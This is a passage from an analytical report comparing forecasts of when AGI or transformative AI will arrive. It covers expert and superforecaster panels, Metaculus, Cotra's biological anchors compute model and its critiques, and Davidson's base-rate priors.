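LEAP's experts seem to expect AI to excel at some kinds of work long before it can do every desk job. In wave 8, their median date for an AI system that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2030, twenty years before their median for AGI. The superforecasters' median was 2028, nineteen years before their median for AGI. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The chance of AGI by 2039, after allowing for the condition, is about 20%.

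On average, the panel's experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at level 9 or 10 on Silver's scale, meaning that it is at least as important as agriculture. This is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. The 35% is only roughly comparable with the 20%, because the first is a mean and the second comes from medians, but the difference suggests that many panelists think AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

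Participants in the institute's earlier tournament, the XPT, recorded the arguments behind such forecasts. For four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and debated them over several rounds, and were rewarded both for accuracy and for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. Each team then summarised its discussions, and Hadshar quotes the summaries. Forecasters with early dates pointed to decades of progress with no clear sign of slowing, and to researchers reaching milestones sooner than expected. Some accepted the scaling hypothesis, that bigger models trained with more computing power will be enough, without new theoretical breakthroughs. Forecasters with late dates replied that deep learning might be a dead end for AGI, or that progress would require a much better understanding of human thought.

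One team traced most of its disagreement to which evidence its members used. Some projected the trend of the last year or two, and others considered about 75 years of AI research and its many over-optimistic predictions. New models add to the evidence for the first approach every few months, while the record of failed predictions changes little, so one would expect forecasters who rely on the longer history to have moved towards earlier dates since 2022.

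The superforecasters have done so. One XPT question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Like LEAP's vote, it relied on human judgment, so the two can be fairly compared.

| Group | Made | Who must agree that AGI exists | Chance by mid-century | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom | 20.5% by 2050 | 74.8% |
| XPT experts | 2022 | Bostrom | 45.5% by 2050 | 85% |
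| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Most LEAP panelists | 40% by 2047 | 80% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most LEAP panelists | 40% by 2050 | 80% |

The 2022 figures come from Hadshar, and the mid-century figures for 2026 come from multiplying the panel's two answers. The superforecasters' chance by mid-century has roughly doubled, and they now agree with the experts. The experts' figures have hardly changed, whereas the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts brought their date forward from 2060 to 2042 between 2022 and the end of 2024. Bostrom might be easier to convince than a majority of a mixed panel, and this difference would hide some movement among the experts. Also, only 12 to 15 experts answered the question in 2022. Still, there is little sign that experts on forecasting panels have responded to the new systems as strongly as published AI researchers have.

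### Samotsvety

Samotsvety's forecast of January 2023 gave a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. Drawing a straight line between those figures gives a median of about 2042, and assuming a constant yearly chance between those years gives 2040. The group also gave an 81% chance by 2100, according to Hadshar.

The group's median forecast for AGI falls in the early 2040s, but the forecasters considered every year of that decade less likely than the years just ahead of them. Their figures imply that, if AGI has not already arrived, its yearly chance of arriving is about 5% up to 2030, about 3% from then until 2050, and a little over 1% for the rest of the century. They thought that if AGI did not come soon, the problem was probably harder than it looked.

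According to 80,000 Hours, Samotsvety's dates were already much earlier than those it gave in 2022. Eli Lifland, one of the group's leaders, later contributed to the *AI 2027* project, which forecast a roughly 25% chance of "superhuman coders" arriving in 2027. Superhuman coding is a narrower achievement than AGI, so this is not a new AGI date from the group.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, which it combines into a single curve. Its main AGI question has received nearly 2,000 forecasts and sets four conditions that an AI system must meet, one of which involves general robotic abilities.

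| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

The 2022 figure comes from Hadshar, and the other figures come from 80,000 Hours. The crowd's median was already at the start of the 2040s a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It shifted earlier by another nine years over the next just over two years, and then shifted later by two years during 2025. On the day of the October 2022 figure, the site's question about a weaker form of AGI had a median of 2028.

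80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI, so a system that could do any remote job might still fail. It also considers the definition too loose because none of the conditions tests whether a system can work independently for long periods or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system that passed might be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP's definition doesn't include robotics but covers every desk job, which could explain part of the 17-year gap between the two medians.

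The definition is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because a similar one appeared in 2022 between two crowds answering more similar questions. The XPT question concerned a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an Atari game. Unlike the Metaculus question, it didn't require robotics, so if anything it should have produced an earlier date. But the XPT superforecasters gave a median of 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, when the Metaculus forecast was 2040. Both crowds had access to the same public information, so the difference probably came from who was in them. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours thinks the site's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI. It has the same reservation about Samotsvety.

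### Small crowds that read each other

Recruited panels reduce self-selection, but they are small. With 58 superforecasters, as in LEAP's second wave, chance alone could put the group's median anywhere between about the 37th and the 63rd percentile of what all such forecasters would say. If superforecasters disagree about AGI as much as LEAP's experts disagree on a typical question, that range covers about 13 years, so the three-year gap between the two groups in wave 8 is weak evidence of a real difference. The XPT experts' median of 2046 is even less reliable, because it comes from 23 or 24 people, only nine of whom specialised in the subject.

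The forecasts are also not fully independent. XPT teams cited Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and Ajeya Cotra's model of computing power to explain their dates. One team suggested that, without strong arguments to the contrary, "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question for longer. Deferring is sensible for an individual, but it means one influential forecast can be repeated in several others. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. That independence is doubtful where forecasters on one platform use another platform's results as evidence.

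Wording affects skilled forecasters' answers too. After the XPT, the institute asked participants for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median was 13%. During the tournament, the superforecasters who answered the Bostrom question had given 21% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, which implies roughly 43% by 2070. The experts gave 25% in the follow-up, compared with the 62% implied by their tournament answers. The follow-up used a stricter definition, had a different mix of respondents and offered no reward for accuracy, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But a threefold difference within one tournament's participants is at least as striking as the framing effects in the AI Impacts surveys.

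Forecasters are hard to reward on questions that will not resolve for decades. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which human entrants share $5,000 according to the points they earn on questions that resolve within months. A forecast about 2050 cannot be scored in time for such a contest. LEAP's organisers could check whether the panelists who do best on short-term questions also give earlier AGI dates, but they would then have to assume that the same skill applies to short-term and long-term questions.

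There is little evidence that it does. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in the same article, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict them 60 days ahead. A forecast made in 2026 about 2050 is for a date nearly thirty times as far ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally overall on 38 XPT questions that resolved by mid-2025, so short-term results don't favour either group's date.

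AI forecasters face the same limit. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times explains that developers can improve such systems by rerunning them on past events with snapshots of old data. This method works only for questions whose answers are already known.

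## Dates derived from computing power: from the human brain to the training run

Unlike surveys and panels, some forecasts calculate the date of human-level AI from estimates of how much computing power it needs and how fast developers are gaining that power. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050. Much the same calculation gives about 2030 with the growth rates that researchers have measured since then.

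### Matching the speed of the brain

The simplest version starts with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs. The forecaster then extends the trend in computer prices to find the year when an affordable machine reaches that speed.

In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that cheap hardware would match the brain in the 2020s. His date, which refers only to hardware, rests on an estimate that matching the brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second. He got this figure by scaling up the computing power needed to imitate the retina, which programmers could already do.

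In a 2005 book, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to reach the brain's speed around 2020 and software to match human intelligence by 2029. His more famous date, 2045, is for the "singularity", when he expects machine intelligence to exceed that of all humanity many times over. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, compared the number of transistors on a chip with the number of neurons in a brain. In 2017 he said that the singularity would come within 30 years, or by 2047, and spoke of a single chip with an IQ of 10,000.

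Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, not 2045. Son's date of 2047 happens to match the 2023 AI Impacts result, but he was forecasting something far beyond human intelligence.

The method's first step is weak because estimates of the brain's speed range from about 10^12 to more than 10^18 operations per second, and the choice among them can move the date by fifty years. An Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 that cost around $10,000, performs about 2 × 10^13. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, $10,000 of hardware passed the lowest estimate in about 2009 and will reach 10^18 in about 2059.

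Even a correct estimate would only give a date for the hardware. A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program to be intelligent. Developers now produce that program by training a model on data, which takes far more computation than running the model, and Moravec's forecast didn't allow for this. A reader of Cotra's 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* calculated that a brain performing 10^14 operations per second would perform about 10^23 in thirty years. OpenAI had used about three times as many to train GPT-3, a language model far less capable than an adult.

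### How the biological anchors model works

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, rather than to run an AI, and when somebody could afford that much. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post releasing her forecasting model, she warned that she had not yet settled many of the inputs.

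Nobody knows how much computation the training would take, so Cotra used six guesses. Each is tied to a quantity in biology, which is where the model's name comes from. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the assumptions behind each guess.

| Anchor | What training a transformative model takes | Rough size in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation that a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^24 |
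| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback after about half a minute | 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after about nine hours | 10^33 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after about a year | 10^36 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained in a process resembling evolution | 10^33 |
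| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The sizes are round figures. The first four follow from a brain speed of 10^15 operations per second, the middle of the range above, though Cotra used a wide range of values for every anchor. The last two are common readings of her report. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives 10^45 for evolution, but even the lower figure given here is about 10^18 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

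For the neural network anchors, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

training FLOP = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The first factor assumes that the model needs about as much computation as a brain to process one second of experience. The second is the "effective horizon length", meaning how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be months for a model learning to run a research project. The number of data points comes from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's size, training data and performance. Cotra's central figure was about 22 trillion data points.

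For a short horizon, she assumed a range from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a middle value of 32. The requirement is then 10^15 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^29. It grows in proportion to the horizon, so a horizon of nine hours raises it a thousandfold and a horizon of a year raises it a millionfold.

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, including 30% for the medium horizon. She gave the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors 25% together, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. The weighted anchors combine into a single curve that shows how likely it is that a particular amount of computation would be enough.

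The other half of the model forecasts how much computation a developer can afford. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost more than 3,000 times the world's annual output. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result at about the same pace. Companies' spending on their largest training runs would also grow, though not at the same rate forever.

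Combining the two halves gives the probability, by each year, that a developer can afford enough computation. Hadshar lists it as about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The curve reaches 50% in 2053. Cotra rounded this to 2050 for her published median, which also fitted her overall judgement at the time.

Cotra distinguished between being able to afford a training run and having transformative AI. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, because developers would also need datasets, testing and regulatory approval. She expected them to be too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then. For dates 10 to 50 years ahead, a range that includes a 2020 forecast of 2050, she could not say which error would be larger, so she left the model's output unadjusted.

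She also left out events that might halt normal progress, so this is another conditional forecast. One reader of her 2022 update argued that regulation could be such an event. If access to computing power limits AI progress, chip factories are an obvious place for governments to intervene, because they cost billions of dollars and nobody can hide them. If regulation delayed progress by 20 years, the reader added, forecasts that assumed no slowdown would look bad in hindsight.

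In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, called Cotra's model the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew. He also argued that if models and hardware kept improving at anything like Cotra's rates, even the largest requirements on the list would probably become affordable this century, a conclusion that needs few of the model's assumptions. This supports the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century much better than it supports a particular year in the 2040s.

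### Why the growth rate decides the date

The whole model reduces to one division:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that a transformative model needs 11.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

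| Orders gained per year | Growth in effective compute | Years to wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5x a year | 29 | 2049 |
| 0.8 | 6.3x a year | 14 | 2034 |
| 1.18 | 15x a year (compute 5x, efficiency 3x) | 10 | 2030 |

The first row is close to Cotra's long-run assumptions. Halving the price of computing every two and a half years adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, improving algorithms at the same pace adds another 0.12, and the remaining 0.16 has to come from larger budgets.

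The date depends more on the assumed growth rate than on the computing requirement. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of a million, which adds 15 years to the wait at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and five years at 1.18. Doubling the growth rate halves the whole wait. Most readers still argued about the brain and evolution, because those were the strange parts of the report.

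In an experiment described in Hadshar's overview, the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's curve for the computing power required but replaced her growth assumptions with ones inferred from the XPT superforecasters' answers in 2022. The chance of affordable training fell to about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. A straight line between a further value of about 35% for 2070 and the 2100 value puts the median in the late 2080s. The same model and biological assumptions thus gave dates more than thirty years apart, depending on who supplied the growth rates.

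### From 2050 to 2040, and then to the early 2030s

In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had given it a 15% chance by 2036.

Her most important reason was a change in what she counted as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. In her example, if human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made their field ten times faster would cut that to one year. A system that automates a single field would probably be smaller than one that automates them all, and it could learn from short tasks such as writing and testing code. Much of the ten-year shift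 therefore came from an easier target, which is not evidence that progress was faster than she had thought.

The easier target also lowered her estimate of the horizon. She had believed that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would require long tasks with late feedback. An AI that only had to speed up AI research might not need to learn so efficiently. She gave new weight to an anchor for a scaled-up language model with a horizon of about one second, compared with 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor. That lowers the computing requirement by one and a half orders of magnitude, or nearly four years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

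She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this error brings the date forward by another two and a half years at the same rate. She made smaller adjustments because profitable AI products might attract more research money and because language models had beaten forecasts on several tests. The continued success of deep learning changed her estimate only a little, since she had already given it an 80% chance of being enough.

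Although the new median was 2040, Cotra's 2022 forecast gave transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving in the decade that followed. The yearly probability was almost 4% between 2036 and 2040 and then 1% until 2050. Some readers found the drop too sudden. Cotra explained that companies could raise spending quickly while it was low but would find this much harder later, so progress would slow if the boom had not produced transformative AI by then. She agreed that the numbers might shift if she thought about them for longer. Her forecast counts against AI arriving in the 2040s, because she thought it would most likely come before 2040 or after 2050.

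She acknowledged pressures on her judgement. A large change to a published date would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to change it too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and almost all the criticism she heard was that her dates were too late.

She has since revised her forecast again. In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours, she said that AI better than any human expert at every task that can be done remotely on a computer would probably arrive in the early 2030s. This date is several years earlier than her 2022 forecast, even though the target is harder.

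In January 2026 she published forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 5% chance that such AI would exist by the end of the year and a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated. She would count research as almost fully automated if the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and see progress slow by less than a quarter.

Within weeks, Cotra concluded that her forecasts for software had been too cautious. She had expected the best AI to reach a time horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate by December. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, though with a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she kept her 10% probability for full automation of AI research during the year and called it much more likely within three to five years. She now works at METR,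 and these forecasts rest more on its measurements than on biological anchors.

### Does the brain fix the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the biological approach. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the dispute, divides his case into three parts. He thought biological quantities should not serve as anchors for AI at all. He also expected paradigm shifts, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent. And he thought Cotra's date was too late.

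The first point is persuasive because a brain and a computer may not reach the same ability by similar means or with a similar amount of computation. A forecaster who uses one to measure the other needs some reason to think the two amounts are about equal, and the anchors do not provide one.

In 2022 the "Chinchilla" paper showed that developers could get better models from the same computation by making them smaller and training them on more data. Although this helped anyone trying to build powerful AI quickly, it pushed the date in Cotra's model later, because she had assumed a model size based on the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. Readers of the update pointed out this oddity, and one suggested that the brain might be larger than its abilities require, because an animal cannot easily get more data by living twice as long. If so, an AI could match people with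 a much smaller network, and the brain's size would be a poor guide to the minimum needed.

Yudkowsky compared paradigm shifts to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could build in 1920. No amount of engine power would have let anyone build one in 1900. He argued that AI would come before 2050 without relying on any particular invention, because either deep learning would succeed before then or it would be slow enough that researchers would find something better.

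In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends part of Cotra's model against Yudkowsky. The high and low anchors roughly cancel, so removing all but a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the date. By 2026, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred. Most progress had come from larger training runs and gradual improvements to algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Alexander concedes that the argument for an earlier date has held up, because deep learning succeeded early.

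A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, rejects almost all of this. Its argument is that rough estimation works when every factor is slightly wrong. If five factors are each off by about 2x, the errors partly offset each other and the result is typically off by less than 5x. But if one factor has no connection with reality, neither the other factors nor averaging can correct it. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms perform over 90% of the computation. That computation has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a human mind, and an analyst who keeps such a figure in the average gives readers reason to doubt the other figures.

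The cancellation Alexander describes shows that Cotra's choice of weights had little influence on the date. But all of the neural network anchors rest on the same comparison with the brain, so the cancellation cannot show that the middle of the range was in the right place, and Yudkowsky's critique stands on that point.

Jennifer Lin raised a related problem with the evolution anchor, which is mainly used as an upper limit. Evolution produced human intelligence once, so repeating its computation should be enough to do so again. In *Biological Anchors external review*, Lin objects that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a suitable one and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a set, the anchor sets no limit. She also gives reasons to doubt that the AI architectures of 2022 could scale up to AGI. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* adds that a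 replay of evolution would have to simulate the world the animals lived in. One reply in the discussion was that shortcuts might save six orders of magnitude, and that developers would never come near the evolution anchor anyway.

The two sides also disagree about whether a paradigm shift has begun. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do more computation while they answer, which they call test-time compute. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* cites estimates of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5. By these estimates, GPT-5 took 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier steps in the series were increases of about 100 times. If a new generation needs so little extra training compute, something outside Cotra's variables is contributing to progress, roughly as Yudkowsky predicted.

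A commenter there answered that test-time compute had given the field about two years of progress almost free but could not keep doing so, since long computations soon cost more than hiring a person. Alexander considers the change real but too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Training compute has clearly become a less complete measure of progress than it was in 2020. The date depends much more on whether such gains continue than on whether this counts as a new paradigm, and one example is not enough to tell whether they will.

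### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra's growth assumptions, unlike her anchors, can be checked against what has happened since. In 2025 John Crox compared them with Epoch AI's measurements while reviewing a later model by Tom Davidson, which also accounts for AI's contribution to its own development. Astral Codex Ten reports the results.

| Growth per year | Cotra's expectation in 2020 | Epoch AI's figure |
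|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Compute used for training | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On this comparison, Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices and company spending were fairly close, even though she made them years before the boom in data centres. She did not allow for longer training runs, which probably account for much of the difference in the second row.

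Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add up. In the illustration above, changing only the growth rate for algorithms, from 0.12 orders of magnitude a year to the measured 0.48, moves the date from 2049 to 2035. Using Epoch AI's figures for every input gives 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median was 2030, a year for which Cotra's original model had given a probability of 8%.

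At the expected growth rate of 3.6x a year, the gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude would close in about 2041. Cotra's median is later, in the 2050s, because she did not expect that rate to last. She assumed that spending on a single training run cannot keep outgrowing the economy for decades, an assumption that is still untested.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition models from successive years until each performed as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, which meant the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of roughly two and a half years for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test but would improve a transformative model only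 indirectly. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

Her adjustment caused the smaller part of the mistake. Halving every 16 months corresponds to growth of 1.7x a year, and using that rate unchanged would have closed only about 30% of the gap between her estimate and 3.0x on a logarithmic scale. The larger part came from her evidence. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and had little room left for improvement, while the most advanced language models had a great deal.

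That finding is also a reason for caution about the new figure. If the rate depends so heavily on the task, 3.0x may hold only for the tasks on which people have measured it. Nobody has trained a model that everyone accepts as transformative, so nobody can say how quickly the cost of training one has been falling.

Several people saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the model assumed decades of further growth in hardware, but also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. In 2022 a reader asked Cotra about newer data, attributed to Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, which suggested that efficiency was doubling every year. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also expected faster progress. He added that Cotra had entered prices and algorithmic progress as single values rather than ranges, so all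 the uncertainty in her forecast came from the anchors and the output looked more certain than it was. A range of 1.3x to 3x for algorithms would have spread the illustration's date across 2035 to 2049, even with the biological anchors unchanged.

The superforecasters' growth assumptions of 2022 fared worse still. They were slower than Cotra's, and hers were already too slow.

### The part nobody has tested

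These corrections all concern growth. The requirement of 11.5 orders of magnitude is as uncertain as it was in 2020, so a recalculated date of 2030 is subject to all of that uncertainty.

GPT-4 is some evidence against the lowest anchor. By the estimates above, its training took about 20 times the computation of a human lifetime, yet it could not do most of a remote worker's job. Alexander also considers the shortest horizon too short, since AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and are getting close to doing tasks that take hours, yet AGI has not arrived. He thinks a horizon of years is unnecessary, because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. He cites a guess by the AI Futures team, the group behind *AI 2027*, that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously improve itself. With a one-month horizon, Cotra's formula gives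 about 6 × 10^34 FLOP, close to the requirement in the illustration.

However, this comparison mixes two quantities. The horizon in Cotra's formula is the delay before feedback during training, while METR's time horizon describes what finished systems can do. Developers trained current systems largely to predict the next word, with feedback after about a second, and those systems now complete software tasks that take people hours. If that continues, the long-horizon anchors are too high and the remaining gap is smaller than the illustration suggests. But recent systems have also been trained on longer tasks, so training with short feedback delays may not fully explain their abilities.

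Effective compute grew 10.7x a year in the six years from 2020, or about 6.2 orders of magnitude in total, which is more than half of the assumed gap. At that pace, effective compute would pass the short-horizon anchor in about 2027, the medium one in about 2030 and the long one in about 2033. The central anchors can therefore be tested in the next few years, which was not possible in the past six. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

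This method no longer gives a date in the 2040s unless one of its two inputs, the compute requirement or the growth rate of effective compute, changes by a large amount. At the recent rate of growth, a date of 2045 would imply a requirement of about 10^49 FLOP, far beyond even the evolution anchor. If the requirement stays at 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, growth in effective compute would have to fall from 10.7x a year to an average of about 1.9x between now and 2045. Such a slowdown is quite possible, because developers cannot multiply their spending every year for two decades, but showing that it is likely takes a separate argument about money, chips and research.

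## Dates derived from base rates and models of economic growth

Forecasters who distrust estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI can instead consider how long ambitious research projects usually take. Davidson (2021) did this for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, and gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. Two years later, he added the effects of AI on the economy and on AI research to Cotra's estimates, producing a model with a median of 2043.

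### Seventy years of failed attempts

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field. Since then this person has learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Each year of research counts as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The chance of success is the same in every trial but unknown, so the estimate of it falls as failures accumulate. If the estimate for the first trial is p, the estimate after n failures is 1 ÷ (1/p + n). For example, an initial estimate of 1 in 300 falls to 1 in 370 after 70 failures.

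To get the chance of going m more years without AGI, multiply the chances of failure for each of those years. Almost everything in the product cancels, which leaves:

chance of no AGI in the next m years = (b + n) ÷ (b + n + m), where b = 1/p − 1

The number b acts as a count of imaginary failures from before the research began. For p = 1/300, b is 299. The years from 1956 to 2025 add 70 real failures, and 25 trials remain until the end of 2050. The chance of no AGI by then is (299 + 70) ÷ (299 + 70 + 25) = 369 ÷ 394, or about 94%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 6%.

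The median date is when the chance of continued failure falls to a half. This happens when m equals b + n, which for p = 1/300 is 369 years after 2025.

| Chance on the first trial | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | AGI by 2050, as seen from the end of 2025 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 26% | 2096 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 17% | 2144 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 13% | 2194 |
| 1/300 | 4% | 6% | 2394 |
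| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 2% | 3094 |

The figures for 2036 are Davidson's, and the other two columns apply his formula to the longer record. The top row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which was proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It is a poor rule for research projects, because it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of work and 91% within ten years. Yet even this very optimistic start gives a median of 2096. Under this formula, an effort that has failed for 70 years has at least an even chance of failing for another 70, so counting years cannot produce a median in the 2040s.

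### Where the first-trial chance comes from

The result depends mostly on p, and the only way to choose p is to decide which other projects AGI resembles. Davidson considers four comparisons:

- Scientific fields have often achieved what they set out to do. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. An optimist could infer a p of 1/50, but the list leaves out the failures, so he also gives a conservative figure of 1/300.
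- Researchers are trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies at once. If each had a p above 1/100, the world should expect more such breakthroughs per decade than seems realistic.
- Technologies that transform work and society are very rare. Counting two of them in history, and allowing for faster progress today, gives a p below 1/130.
- Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the notable open conjectures in a given year.

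He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data but probably the least in common with AGI. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The chance of AGI by 2050 is 13% if p is 1/100 and under 3% if p is 1/900.

The formula also shows that decades of failure, a common argument that AGI is far off, do little to justify strong pessimism. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 has only moved to 1 in 1,070, so almost all of that person's pessimism predates the research. The failures lower an optimist's estimate much more, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 120.

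### Counting researchers or computation

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people than a year in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years worked so far. He set the chance of success per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. Judging by its published papers, AI was growing at about 11% a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as it would in a field growing at the average rate.

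The past then counts as 175 ordinary years of failure, and the 25 years to 2050 count as about 62 ordinary years. With p still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2050 rises from 6% to about 12%. His own estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

He also counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. He inferred from OpenAI's study of image recognition that one doubling of research effort is worth about five doublings of computation. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in training compute counts the same as 11 ordinary years of research. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and a 13% chance if it costs $100 billion. After adding versions with a later starting date, he settled on 15%.

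For his overall forecast, Davidson gave an initial weight of 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1–18% and 5–35%. An XPT forecaster whom Hadshar quotes gives the figure for 2060 as 13%. When Davidson assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, to account for how far the systems of 2020 were from it, the chance by 2036 fell to 4.6%.

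Training compute has since grown much faster than his lower assumption. At the measured rate of 3.6x a year, it multiplied about 2,000 times between 2020 and 2026, the entire increase that the $100 million case assumed by 2036. The formula counts all of that growth as failed trials, so it makes AGI look slightly harder than it did in 2020. Hardly anyone who used the systems of both years would agree. Even if training compute kept growing at 3.6x a year until 2050, the chance of AGI by then would be only about 22% with p at 1/300.

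By design, the method ignores the abilities of existing AI. It also spreads its probability too evenly to represent the view that AGI will probably arrive within a particular decade or two. Davidson had not tested it on historical cases, though he suggested doing so with the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most. It is therefore weak evidence for or against the 2040s, and more useful as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. Raising the probability of AGI by 2050 from 6% to 50% requires evidence about 15 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Much of the disagreement between forecasters who expect AGI early and those who expect it late is about whether recent progress is evidence of that strength.

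### Adding the economy to Cotra's model

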